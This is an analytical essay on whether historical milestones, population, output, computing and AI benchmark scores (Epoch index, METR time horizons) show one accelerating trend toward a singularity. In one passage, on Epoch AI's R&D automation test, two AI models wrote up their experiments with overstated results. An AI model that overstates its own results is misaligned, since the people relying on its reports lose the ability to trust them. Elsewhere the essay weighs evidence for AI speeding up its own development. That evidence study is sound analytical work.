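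The lists also cover different periods. Seven of the 13 contain no dated event from the last 10,000 years, apart from two that mark the present, so they can support a trend in the fossil record but not one in technology. Only Sagan's list and Modis's own reach into the 20th century, and Sagan's puts all of modern science and technology into one final entry dated to the present. The last two canonical milestones, in about 1950 and 1995, therefore come from Modis alone, although they matter most for deciding whether change is still speeding up.

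Where the lists overlap, they agree partly because their compilers relied on the same fossils and textbooks. Even so, dates for the control of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago. A difference of that size barely shows on a chart that covers ten billion years, so the charts make the lists look more consistent than they are.

Coren's list also shows that the straight line is weak evidence for when a singularity would happen. Coren counted years back from 2140 and Schmidhuber from 2040, but for events thousands of years ago, a century's difference in the end date hardly moves a point on a logarithmic axis. Modis fitted an S-curve to Coren's events and got a midpoint around 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with his own midpoint of 1990, but added that it must be partly luck.

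The 2025 version isn't much more independent. It combines lists by Sagan, by Boyer, and by Modis and a colleague with one that ChatGPT produced and Modis edited. Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the scientists he credits with additions saw his list first and suggested only one or two events each. An AI system trained on recent human writing is also likely to share its emphasis. Lists written centuries ago would be better evidence, because they would show whether the point of convergence depends on when the author lived.

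### Milestones as combinations

Bellina and colleagues offer a mechanism that would make the acceleration real. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Three elements allow seven combinations (three single elements, three pairs and one triple), ten allow 1,023, and 27 allow about 134 million. Larger combinations are harder to achieve, so the model gives each combination of i elements a weight of α^i, with α between 0 and 1. Adding them all up gives

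dM/dt = ν[(1 + α)^M − 1]

where M is the number of milestones so far and ν sets the timescale. Once M is large, each new milestone multiplies the rate by 1 + α. The fitted values of α are 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, so each milestone makes the next ones arrive 67% or 84% faster.

If ρ is the rate dM/dt, the equation implies that

dρ/dt = βρ², where β = ln(1 + α)

so the rate of milestones follows a hyperbola. For population, Bellina and colleagues count only pairs, because reproduction takes two people. The number of possible pairs grows as the square of the population, which leads to the same equation as Kremer's model, so here the population itself follows a hyperbola. They conclude that some earlier work, including Korotayev's, was wrong to attribute both patterns to the same process. If so, the similar curves are not evidence for one shared trend, which the argument's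 fifth premise requires.

The mathematical distinction is sound, but the proposed causes are less convincing. People don't have twice as many children when they have twice as many possible partners, and Kremer's explanation, based on ideas, is more plausible. For milestones, Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism, so they allow every combination. But the list includes the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which is hard to explain as the result of any combination of earlier milestones.

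A good fit doesn't show whether change is accelerating either. In the historian's list above, where nothing accelerates, each gap is half of the remaining time. That corresponds to a β of 0.5 and an α of about 0.65, almost the same as for Modis's milestones.

Bellina and colleagues' fits put the singularity in 2058 for Modis's list, give or take 18 years, and in 2016 for Panov's, give or take 3. The first date is wrong because Modis counted his milestones back from 2000, but Bellina and colleagues counted the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the internet in 2015. Correcting this moves the singularity to 2038 and their forecasts for the next two milestones from 2045 and 2065 to 2025 and 2045. The 2025 forecast is only two years from Modis's date for AI.

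The paper also argues that a model with separate steps never reaches infinity, because real milestones come one at a time, and it offers the forecast for 2065 as an example of passing the singularity safely. This would be true if the steps had a fixed length, but the forecast takes one step per milestone, and each step is about two-thirds as long as the last. The lengths of the steps therefore add up to a finite time, so by Ord's theorem the model still reaches infinity, in about 2103 on the paper's dating or 2083 with the correction. Bellina and colleagues do say that anyone forecasting further ahead should refit the model as new milestones arrive.

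The paper also examines American patents, which avoid the memory problem because the patent office records each one at the time. Patents combine technologies too, and the office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it uses. The number of distinct codes grew linearly until about 1980, while the number of patents grew exponentially with the number of codes. Patents therefore grew exponentially over time from the late 19th century, with no singularity. They vary widely in importance, and changes in the law affect how many are filed, so patent counts don't directly measure turning points. But they are the only series in the paper that counts inventions without anyone deciding afterwards which ones mattered, and they don't show the hyperbola.

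## Measures of AI capability

Testers publish AI models' scores as the models come out, so these records, like patents, don't depend on anyone deciding afterwards which advances mattered. They are also the most direct example of stacked S-curves. On a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks, early models get almost everything wrong, later ones improve quickly, and the last ones get nearly everything right. The benchmark is then too easy to show which models are better, so researchers write a harder one, and a new S-curve begins.

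These curves flatten because models come to answer nearly all of a test's questions correctly, not necessarily because the technology has reached its limit. Because someone can always write a harder test, an endless succession of benchmarks wouldn't show that AI will keep improving. AI development also has paradigms in Kurzweil's sense. Until about 2024, most progress came from training larger models on more data. Since then, much of it has come from reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer.

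### One scale from many tests

The research group Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the share of questions the model gets right is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

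where a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the scores at once. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one tie the two together.

Suppose two tests have difficulties 0 and 4, both with a = 1, and each new model's capability is 2 higher than the last.

| Model | C | e^C | Easy test | Hard test |
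|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Second | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 55 | 98% | 50% |
| Fourth | 6 | 403 | 99.8% | 88% |

The same four models' scores flatten on the easy test and rise steeply on the hard one, while C rises in a straight line and e^C grows exponentially. Epoch AI plots C, so a steady rise in its index means exponential growth in e^C, as with chess ratings. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a score of 174 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 87.

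Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier pace. Epoch AI judged the new score above the trend. About a week later, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2's score.

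Whether a faster rise in the index means faster progress depends on whether every point represents the same amount of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no scale for AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on a thermometer, but a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, and a large increase can reflect a small gain. This is a serious objection to any claim about the exact shape of the curve, but observers can still tell that progress on one fixed scale is faster than it was two years ago.

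### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, gets round the problem of arbitrary units by measuring difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. A kind of average (the geometric mean) of the successful times becomes the task's length. Where nobody produced a reliable time, METR uses an estimate.
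2. Each AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and reads off the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *time horizon*.

The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β says how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the tasks it could do 80% of the time were only a little over an hour long.

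A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take 12 hours for capable people new to the project. Models usually finish several times faster. The tasks are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking, so a model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 12-hour job.

Unlike a percentage, the horizon has no upper limit. It could even become infinite, like the time between failures in Ord's example, but this would mean only that no task in the set was too long for the model to have a 50% chance of completing it.

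The next table gives the doubling time of the best models' horizons. METR (2026) published the figures in January 2026, when it enlarged its task set from 170 to 228.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

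The new set had no results for models from before 2023, so METR used the old results for those models in the top row. The common claim that horizons double about every four months comes from the 131-day figure. A further update in November 2026 added much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update showed some capabilities still improving exponentially.

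#### How reliable are the horizons?

The best models have become hard to measure. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A model's fitted horizon can also fall when its results improve. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the point where it crosses 50% success toward longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few of them.

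The doubling time is much more robust than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time would still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are.

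### Has the trend steepened?

AI progress has almost certainly accelerated on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it tested. The exception was WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models work without outside tools. Companies hadn't concentrated on training for that setup, and there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

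The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. In both fields, companies have relied heavily on *reinforcement learning*, which lets a model try many problems and strengthens whatever led to right answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer. METR's November update included work that needs judgement. Models designed new AI tests, but the METR staff who scored them didn't consider any useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The acceleration on checkable tasks therefore doesn't yet show that human capability in general is accelerating.

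The timing suggests a change of paradigm. On METR's new task set, two versions of GPT-4 released eight months apart in 2023 have time horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Growth sped up sharply in 2024, and the first reasoning models appeared that September. The 89-day doubling time is short partly because it measures growth from the end of a flat period. The 196-day figure averages over flat and fast periods, as the envelope of a series of S-curves should.

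The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would be temporary. Reinforcement learning started as a small part of companies' computing budgets, so they could expand it much faster than the budgets themselves. Once it makes up a sizeable share, it can't keep outgrowing the total. The post therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, but there is little sign of a slowdown so far.

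Progress may have sped up again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes the company's unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

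Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single sudden jump with the same rate of progress before and after it, but argues that the unreleased internal models rule this out. When METR included models from all developers, not just Anthropic, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

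The evidence best supports one clear increase in pace in 2024 and a probable, smaller one since late 2025. That is more than a single switch from one exponential to a faster one, but it could be two such switches rather than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed the opposite reading. They fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to slow.

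They also fitted a stack of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning. The two parts multiply because reasoning greatly improves a good base model but is of little use without one. The base curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

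Ge and colleagues also proved that growth slows in such a stack when it is the product of k identical S-curves with midpoints evenly spaced in time. Before the first midpoint, every curve is growing exponentially, so the product grows like e^(kx), where x is time. Each curve stops contributing to growth after its midpoint, so the growth rate falls from k to k − 1, then to k − 2, and finally to zero.

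That makes this stack different from the tenfold, 20-year one, in which a new paradigm starts whenever an old one ends. Here the number of paradigms is fixed from the start, so the model produces a plateau whatever the data, which can affect only the plateau's date and height. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the plateau is "baked into" their model unless new breakthroughs arrive.

The evidence for an early date was thin. On Ge and colleagues' measure of error, the single S-curve scored 27 and METR's exponential 340, where lower is better. But they had fitted the S-curve to minimize this measure, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. The measure squares errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts about 2,000 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute one. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined the result. Ge and colleagues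 concede that the comparison isn't fair, and say they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

#### What the next models scored

Models released around June 2025 had time horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes. The single S-curve had its midpoint around that date, and an S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so the curve implied a ceiling of between three and four hours.

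In December 2025, two months before the paper's date, METR had already published a horizon above that ceiling, 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That model isn't among the 15 in the fit. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its uncertainty range, 5 hours, was above the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten ranks this forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame".

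The single S-curve forecast failed almost at once. The two-part version did somewhat better because it allowed growth to continue into the summer of 2026, but it was still too low. It stayed close to METR's old trend, in which the time horizon doubled every 196 days. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that trend would have reached about four hours by the time Opus 4.6 appeared. The two-part forecast also predicted a levelling-off in the second half of 2026, which hasn't appeared, since the Epoch index rose above its trend in November.

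Ge and colleagues may still be right about the structure, since reasoning does look like a separate S-curve on top of an older one and will presumably flatten at some point. They were wrong about how much growth was left in it, which is hard to estimate from the early part of an S-curve. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves because, before growth has visibly slowed, tiny changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

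### Hours and difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalyzes METR's data without that assumption to examine whether human time is a good measure of a task's difficulty for AI. It uses the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for an AI and how that difficulty rises with human time.

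Task difficulty hardly rises with task length between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

The new statistical models also predicted results better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures of accuracy the researchers tried. The researchers repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families (groups of similar tasks), fitted the statistical models to the rest and tried to predict the missing results. Most of the improvement was for AI models of the GPT-4 period with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AI models fell outside METR's uncertainty ranges.

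The overall trend barely changes. The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the most capable models, and Nguyen and Fithian write that they don't challenge the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability on a scale like that of the Epoch index, without converting it into hours. After a simple rescaling, these abilities explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons.

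This close match means that the acceleration since 2024 is in ability too, at least on the scale these models use. METR's published horizons follow ability more closely than they follow true task length, because its straight-line method draws on results from tasks of every length. The rise in horizons is therefore not merely a result of AI models crossing the easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

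Time horizons may be less reliable for longer tasks. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length among the much longer tasks that METR added in November. If month-long tasks were hardly more difficult than day-long ones, a modest gain in ability would raise the horizon from days to weeks and look like the start of a singularity. Steady progress would look like a plateau if difficulty rose steeply over that range.

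### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI test scores can start rising faster because companies spent more or found a better method. But the argument for a coming break in the trend depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the development of even better AI. Davidson's forecast of explosive economic growth depends on the same loop.

METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence in favour. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times the old pace, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also thinks other factors contributed to the initial rise in late 2025.

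Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The published evidence is much stronger for faster progress than for its cause. Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing could also make progress faster.

#### How much faster would researchers have to work?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubled pace would require if AI were the cause. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study.

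1. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If the two had contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so a two- to threefold pace needs four to nine times as much work.
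3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. After some months at the new pace, the necessary increase might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find such gains hard to judge. The calculation also depends heavily on its assumptions. If researchers' work accounted for 70% of discovery instead of half, speeding up discovery 2.5 times would take less than four times the work. Anthropic also reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

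#### Evidence against a large effect

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

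Then in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October report relies on a measured index and the interview on one person's impression, so the report deserves more weight for the period it covers. Both could be accurate if AI's help mostly replaced other sources of progress that were shrinking, or if things changed in the autumn. Companies also have reasons to emphasize this effect to investors and downplay it to regulators.

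Epoch AI tested the ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but neither fully solved the task and both had prior knowledge of the human method.

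This evidence is consistent with METR's results, because a model that can't invent a new training method can still write the code for a researcher's experiment, run it overnight and find the errors by morning. But the evidence also suggests that people still supply the most important ideas. Like economic tasks that resist automation, supplying those ideas could limit the speed-up even if everything else became instant.

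AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic meaningfully, but the size of the effect elsewhere is unclear. This speedup falls short of a runaway process, since progress at a constant doubled pace would still be exponential, only faster. Super-exponential growth requires each improvement to raise the pace again, and so far there is about one year of possible evidence for this. Under Ord's theorem, capability could go to infinity only if the time taken by each round of training and testing also shrank towards zero.

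### What a few years of data can show

METR's series covers about 13 doublings in seven years, whereas the modern hyperbola in world population is based on fewer than four. With that much growth, there is little doubt that the trend was at least exponential on this scale.

It's much harder to tell whether the doubling time will keep shrinking. Suppose it is four months now. It could stay there, or each doubling could take a tenth less time than the one before, in which case the horizon would go to infinity after 40 months. The horizons in these two cases differ by only 22% after the first three doublings of the shrinking case, which take about 11 months, and the gap takes nearly two years to reach a factor of four. METR's measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, although some of that error is common to all models and cancels out of the trend.

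A longer record wouldn't by itself show whether AI capability is on a lasting accelerating trend. Kurzweil had a century of computing data and still mistook two decades of fast growth for part of a permanent acceleration. The fast growth in AI has lasted a much shorter time and has depended on budgets that can't keep rising so quickly.

These data also cannot show whether AI continues an older trend. The tests start in 2019 and share no unit with population, output or the spacing of historical milestones, so a steep curve for AI is equally consistent with an acceleration that began in ancient times and with a feedback loop that began in the 2020s. If AI comes to drive its own improvement, the evidence will come from inside AI laboratories, and the growth of world population since the Stone Age will have little bearing on the question.

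## What the cases share and where they differ

The six bodies of data have no unit in common, but the shapes of their growth are still comparable.

| Case | Proxy | Period | Best-fitting shape | When acceleration stopped | Proposed singularity dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and science | record accelerator energy; number of journals and papers | since about 1930; since about 1700 | exponential, then slower | no lasting acceleration; accelerators slowed around 1990 | none |
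| World population | number of people | 10,000 BC to 2026 | two accelerating curves that meet around 1700 | about 1970 | 2026, 2030, 2052 |
| World output | gross world product | 10,000 BC to 2026 | separate growth modes, or a hyperbola with random shocks | about 1973 | 2047 |
| Computing | calculations per dollar | 1850 to 2025 | exponential, with several changes of rate | mid-2000s | 2045 |
| Turning points | gaps between listed events | origin of life to 2023 | hyperbola or S-curve | 1990s, if it is an S-curve | mostly 2027 to 2040 |
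| AI capability | test scores and time horizons | 2019 to 2026 | exponential, faster since 2024 and probably again since late 2025 | no sign yet | none from these data |

Much of the apparent agreement among the dates comes from the formula. A hyperbola with r = 2 reaches infinity after twice its current doubling time, so any quantity that currently doubles every 10 to 35 years on such a curve will give a date 20 to 70 years away. Kurzweil instead chose 2045 as the year in which he expected computers to be vastly more powerful than all human brains combined.

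### Do the series speed up together?

If the six series reflected one trend, they should speed up and slow down at roughly the same times. Comparing their growth rates is a better test of this than comparing their totals. Totals can't show whether the timing matches, because any two rising series look closely related. Modis gives the example of two straight lines, one nearly vertical and the other nearly flat, which are perfectly correlated although neither describes the other well.

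The evidence for a shared trend is strongest from 1945 to 1970, when population and output were growing faster than ever before and computing had begun to improve rapidly. All three slowed in the 1970s and then diverged. From 1985 to 2006, computing improved faster than in any earlier period, while population growth kept falling, particle accelerators fell far below their earlier trend, and output growth never regained its earlier pace. Since 2024, AI test scores have risen faster, but population and output growth have not, and computing per dollar has improved at an ordinary rate.

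Population and output agree best, but they aren't independent. Output is population multiplied by output per person, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of those two growth rates. Between 1950 and 1973, output grew by nearly 5% a year, and population growth of about 2% a year accounted for two-fifths of that. Output now grows about two percentage points more slowly, and slower population growth accounts for about half of that fall. Historians assume that income per person was nearly constant before 1800, so the two series are practically the same for that period.

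Other cases overlap too. Developers use cheaper computing to train larger AI models, and the most recent turning points on the lists are computers, the internet and AI. That leaves perhaps three separate sets of measurements: population with output, computing with AI, and accelerators.

### Improvement rates across technologies

Six cases are also a poor sample of technology, because people noticed most of them for their fast growth. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 66 technologies, choosing them mainly by what was available. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount in 53 of them, typically by about 7% a year. Only five fell faster than about 11% a year:

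- DNA sequencing, 57%
- hard disks, 44%
- transistors, 39%
- memory chips, 36%
- laser diodes, 30%

The other 13 technologies showed no clear improvement, and nuclear electricity became more expensive. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost per watt of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

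To find out whether these rates were steady, Farmer and Lafond treated each cost as a random walk:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock

Here μ is the technology's average yearly change, which is constant, and the shock is random. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years from past dates, estimating μ each time from only the previous five years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicts, provided that shocks in neighbouring years tend to be similar. So a constant rate describes most technologies fairly well over a decade or two.

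Shocks add up in this model, so a few lucky years can bend a cost curve with no change in the underlying rate. The fastest-improving technologies, which people usually cite as examples of acceleration, also had the largest shocks. But many of the series cover only 15 to 20 years, which is too short to detect slow acceleration. Farmer and Lafond note that longer studies of computing suggest super-exponential growth, and that a constant rate may hold only for 50 years or less.

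A larger survey found a similar spread. The technology think tank ITIF (2020) reports estimates by Anuraag Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Christopher Magee of how fast 1,757 kinds of technology improved between 1976 and 2015. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 288.8% a year for managing certain computer networks, and more than 60% of the technologies are below 12.5% a year. The estimates are based on patents rather than direct measurements of performance. Each technology also has only one rate for the whole period, so the survey can't show whether rates are rising.

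A constant rate of improvement may depend on growing effort. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2016) ask in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* how time relates to measures of effort such as cumulative production. Suppose every doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%. If cumulative production doubles every three years, costs fall by 20% every three years, which is an exponential decline over time. That decline stops being exponential if cumulative production stops growing exponentially.

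Such different rates can also make a total's growth rate rise even when no part's growth rate does. Suppose 99% of a total grows by 3% a year and the remaining 1% by 40%. The total grows by 3.4% in the first year, about 10% in the eleventh and 33% in the twenty-first, then approaches 40%. An index that added up many technologies would behave like this. The economy might not, because people often spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap.

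### When the source of growth changes

A defender of the single trend can accept that the series slow down at different times. On this view, a growing population drove progress until about 1970, computers then took over, and AI is now taking over from both. Each source of progress levels off, much as a paradigm does, while human capability as a whole keeps accelerating. Some dates fit this view quite well. Moore made his prediction in 1965, shortly before population growth peaked, and spending on computing for AI took off after chips had begun to improve more slowly.

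The idea has a plausible mechanism, since progress depends on research and machines might do research. It becomes testable when someone names the next measure in advance, with a rate and a date. Kurzweil did this for computing. He used calculations per dollar throughout, named three-dimensional circuits as the next paradigm and published numerical forecasts, which proved too high. Solomonoff's 1985 model also has a definite measure, the size of the research community, counting both people and machines.

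Without a commitment of this kind, the defence is almost certain to succeed, because its proponents can pick the successor afterwards. If there are 50 series to choose from, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of accelerating in a given decade, at least one will accelerate in 99.5% of decades.

World output is a reasonable common test, because a new source of progress should eventually raise it. If computers had fully replaced population growth as a source of progress, output growth should have kept rising after 1970. It fell instead, even though computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006, so the change from people to computers has not kept the economy accelerating. A change from people to AI still could, and Davidson's threshold of 30% growth a year is a clear standard for judging whether it does.

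Kurzweil avoids this test by making a narrower claim. In a reply published with Modis's chapter, he writes that population and GDP are not information technologies and have nothing to do with his thesis, which concerns the capacity and price-performance of information technology. The slowdown in population growth therefore doesn't count against his thesis, but thousands of years of population and output data can't support it either.

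### Is the larger curve also an S-curve?

Modis accepts that new S-curves follow old ones, but argues that a larger S-curve contains them all. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three waves.

In Modis's construction, the small S-curves last longest in the middle of the large one and become shorter towards both ends. Progressively shorter product generations are then a sign that the ceiling is near, whereas Kurzweil takes them as a sign of acceleration. Modis imagines a worker loading computers onto trucks who notices that model names change three times as often as before. The worker could conclude that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

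He applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest and its successors about half as long, so he judged Windows to be between 69% and 80% exhausted. Windows 10 then broke the pattern by lasting more than six years, longer than XP. Shorter generations don't by themselves show where a ceiling is, because that also depends on how much each generation adds, as the worked stacks showed.

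#### Only a tenfold rise left?

Modis's best-known claim is that exponential trends have only about a tenfold rise left once they begin to matter. He starts from how far an S-curve falls below the exponential it resembles at first. When the S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by

p / (1 − p)

At p = 13% the gap is 15%, which Modis considers unmistakable, and the ceiling is between seven and eight times the current level. To set an upper limit on the remaining growth, he argues that a process below about 10% of its final size can't yet affect society seriously, just as rabbits can still eat a young tree. American oil production was at 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport, so it could still grow 14-fold. He concludes that the remaining growth is between 7-fold and 14-fold.

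The sevenfold figure is a minimum. A curve with no visible bend yet must have at least that much growth left, and it could have a millionfold. Only the rule about serious effects sets a maximum, and computing is a clear exception to it. Banks, airlines and the Moon landings relied on computers by 1970, and computing per dollar has since increased many millionfold.

His chapter also contains forecasts that are now possible to check.

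| Forecast in 2012 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip will rise less than eightfold | about 37-fold by 2022 |
| Internet use outside the United States and the EU will level off at 33% of people, for the time being | about two-thirds of the whole world online by 2022 |
| American economic growth will slow from 2013 | about 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, up from 1.8% over the previous 12 years |

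The transistor forecast was for an eightfold rise, because Moore expected three more generations, each doubling the count. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022. That number matches an Apple processor made of two joined chips, but even one of those chips has 18 times as many transistors as the Intel processor.

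One of Modis's successes was his forecast, from data up to 1988, that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of American deaths, as it had by 1995. His method works less well when the result depends on the period chosen. His S-curve for world population since 1900 levels off below 10 billion, while his curve for the period since AD 0 has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion. He also calls the longer curve 23% complete, which would imply a ceiling of about 26 billion, so either the 23% or the 1.75 trillion must be wrong.

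Kurzweil replied that physics allows computation to improve by a further factor of trillions. Vinge, in a comment printed beside Modis's chapter, asked how much computing and software it would take to create superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far. Vinge's question is more useful because a ceiling on progress matters mainly if it is below what superhuman intelligence requires, whether that is another tenfold rise or a trillionfold one.

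### How long before growth flattens?

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten reply to such arguments, Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects that forecasters keep expecting this to happen at the moment they are writing. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that new solar installations would stop growing, but both trends continued.

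For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so t is 7. The chance that it lasts another seven years is one half, and the chance that it ends within two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The same formula gives a 90% range for the remaining time of about four months to 133 years, so it rules out very little.

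The answer also depends on when the trend began. If it began in 2024, when METR's time horizons started to rise faster, the median is only two more years. By the same reasoning, the possible second acceleration in AI, which is only about a year old, has an even chance of ending within another year.

Lindy's law has a mixed record on the earlier cases. Holton's accelerator data covered about 30 years when he published them in 1962, so the law gives a median end date of about 1992, and the slowdown came around then. But population growth had been accelerating for at least 260 years by 1960. The law would have given the acceleration less than a 4% chance of stopping within ten years, and it stopped around 1970. The law assumes that the observer arrives at a random point in a trend's life, but people are more likely to write about a trend when it has become extreme, which may be near its end.

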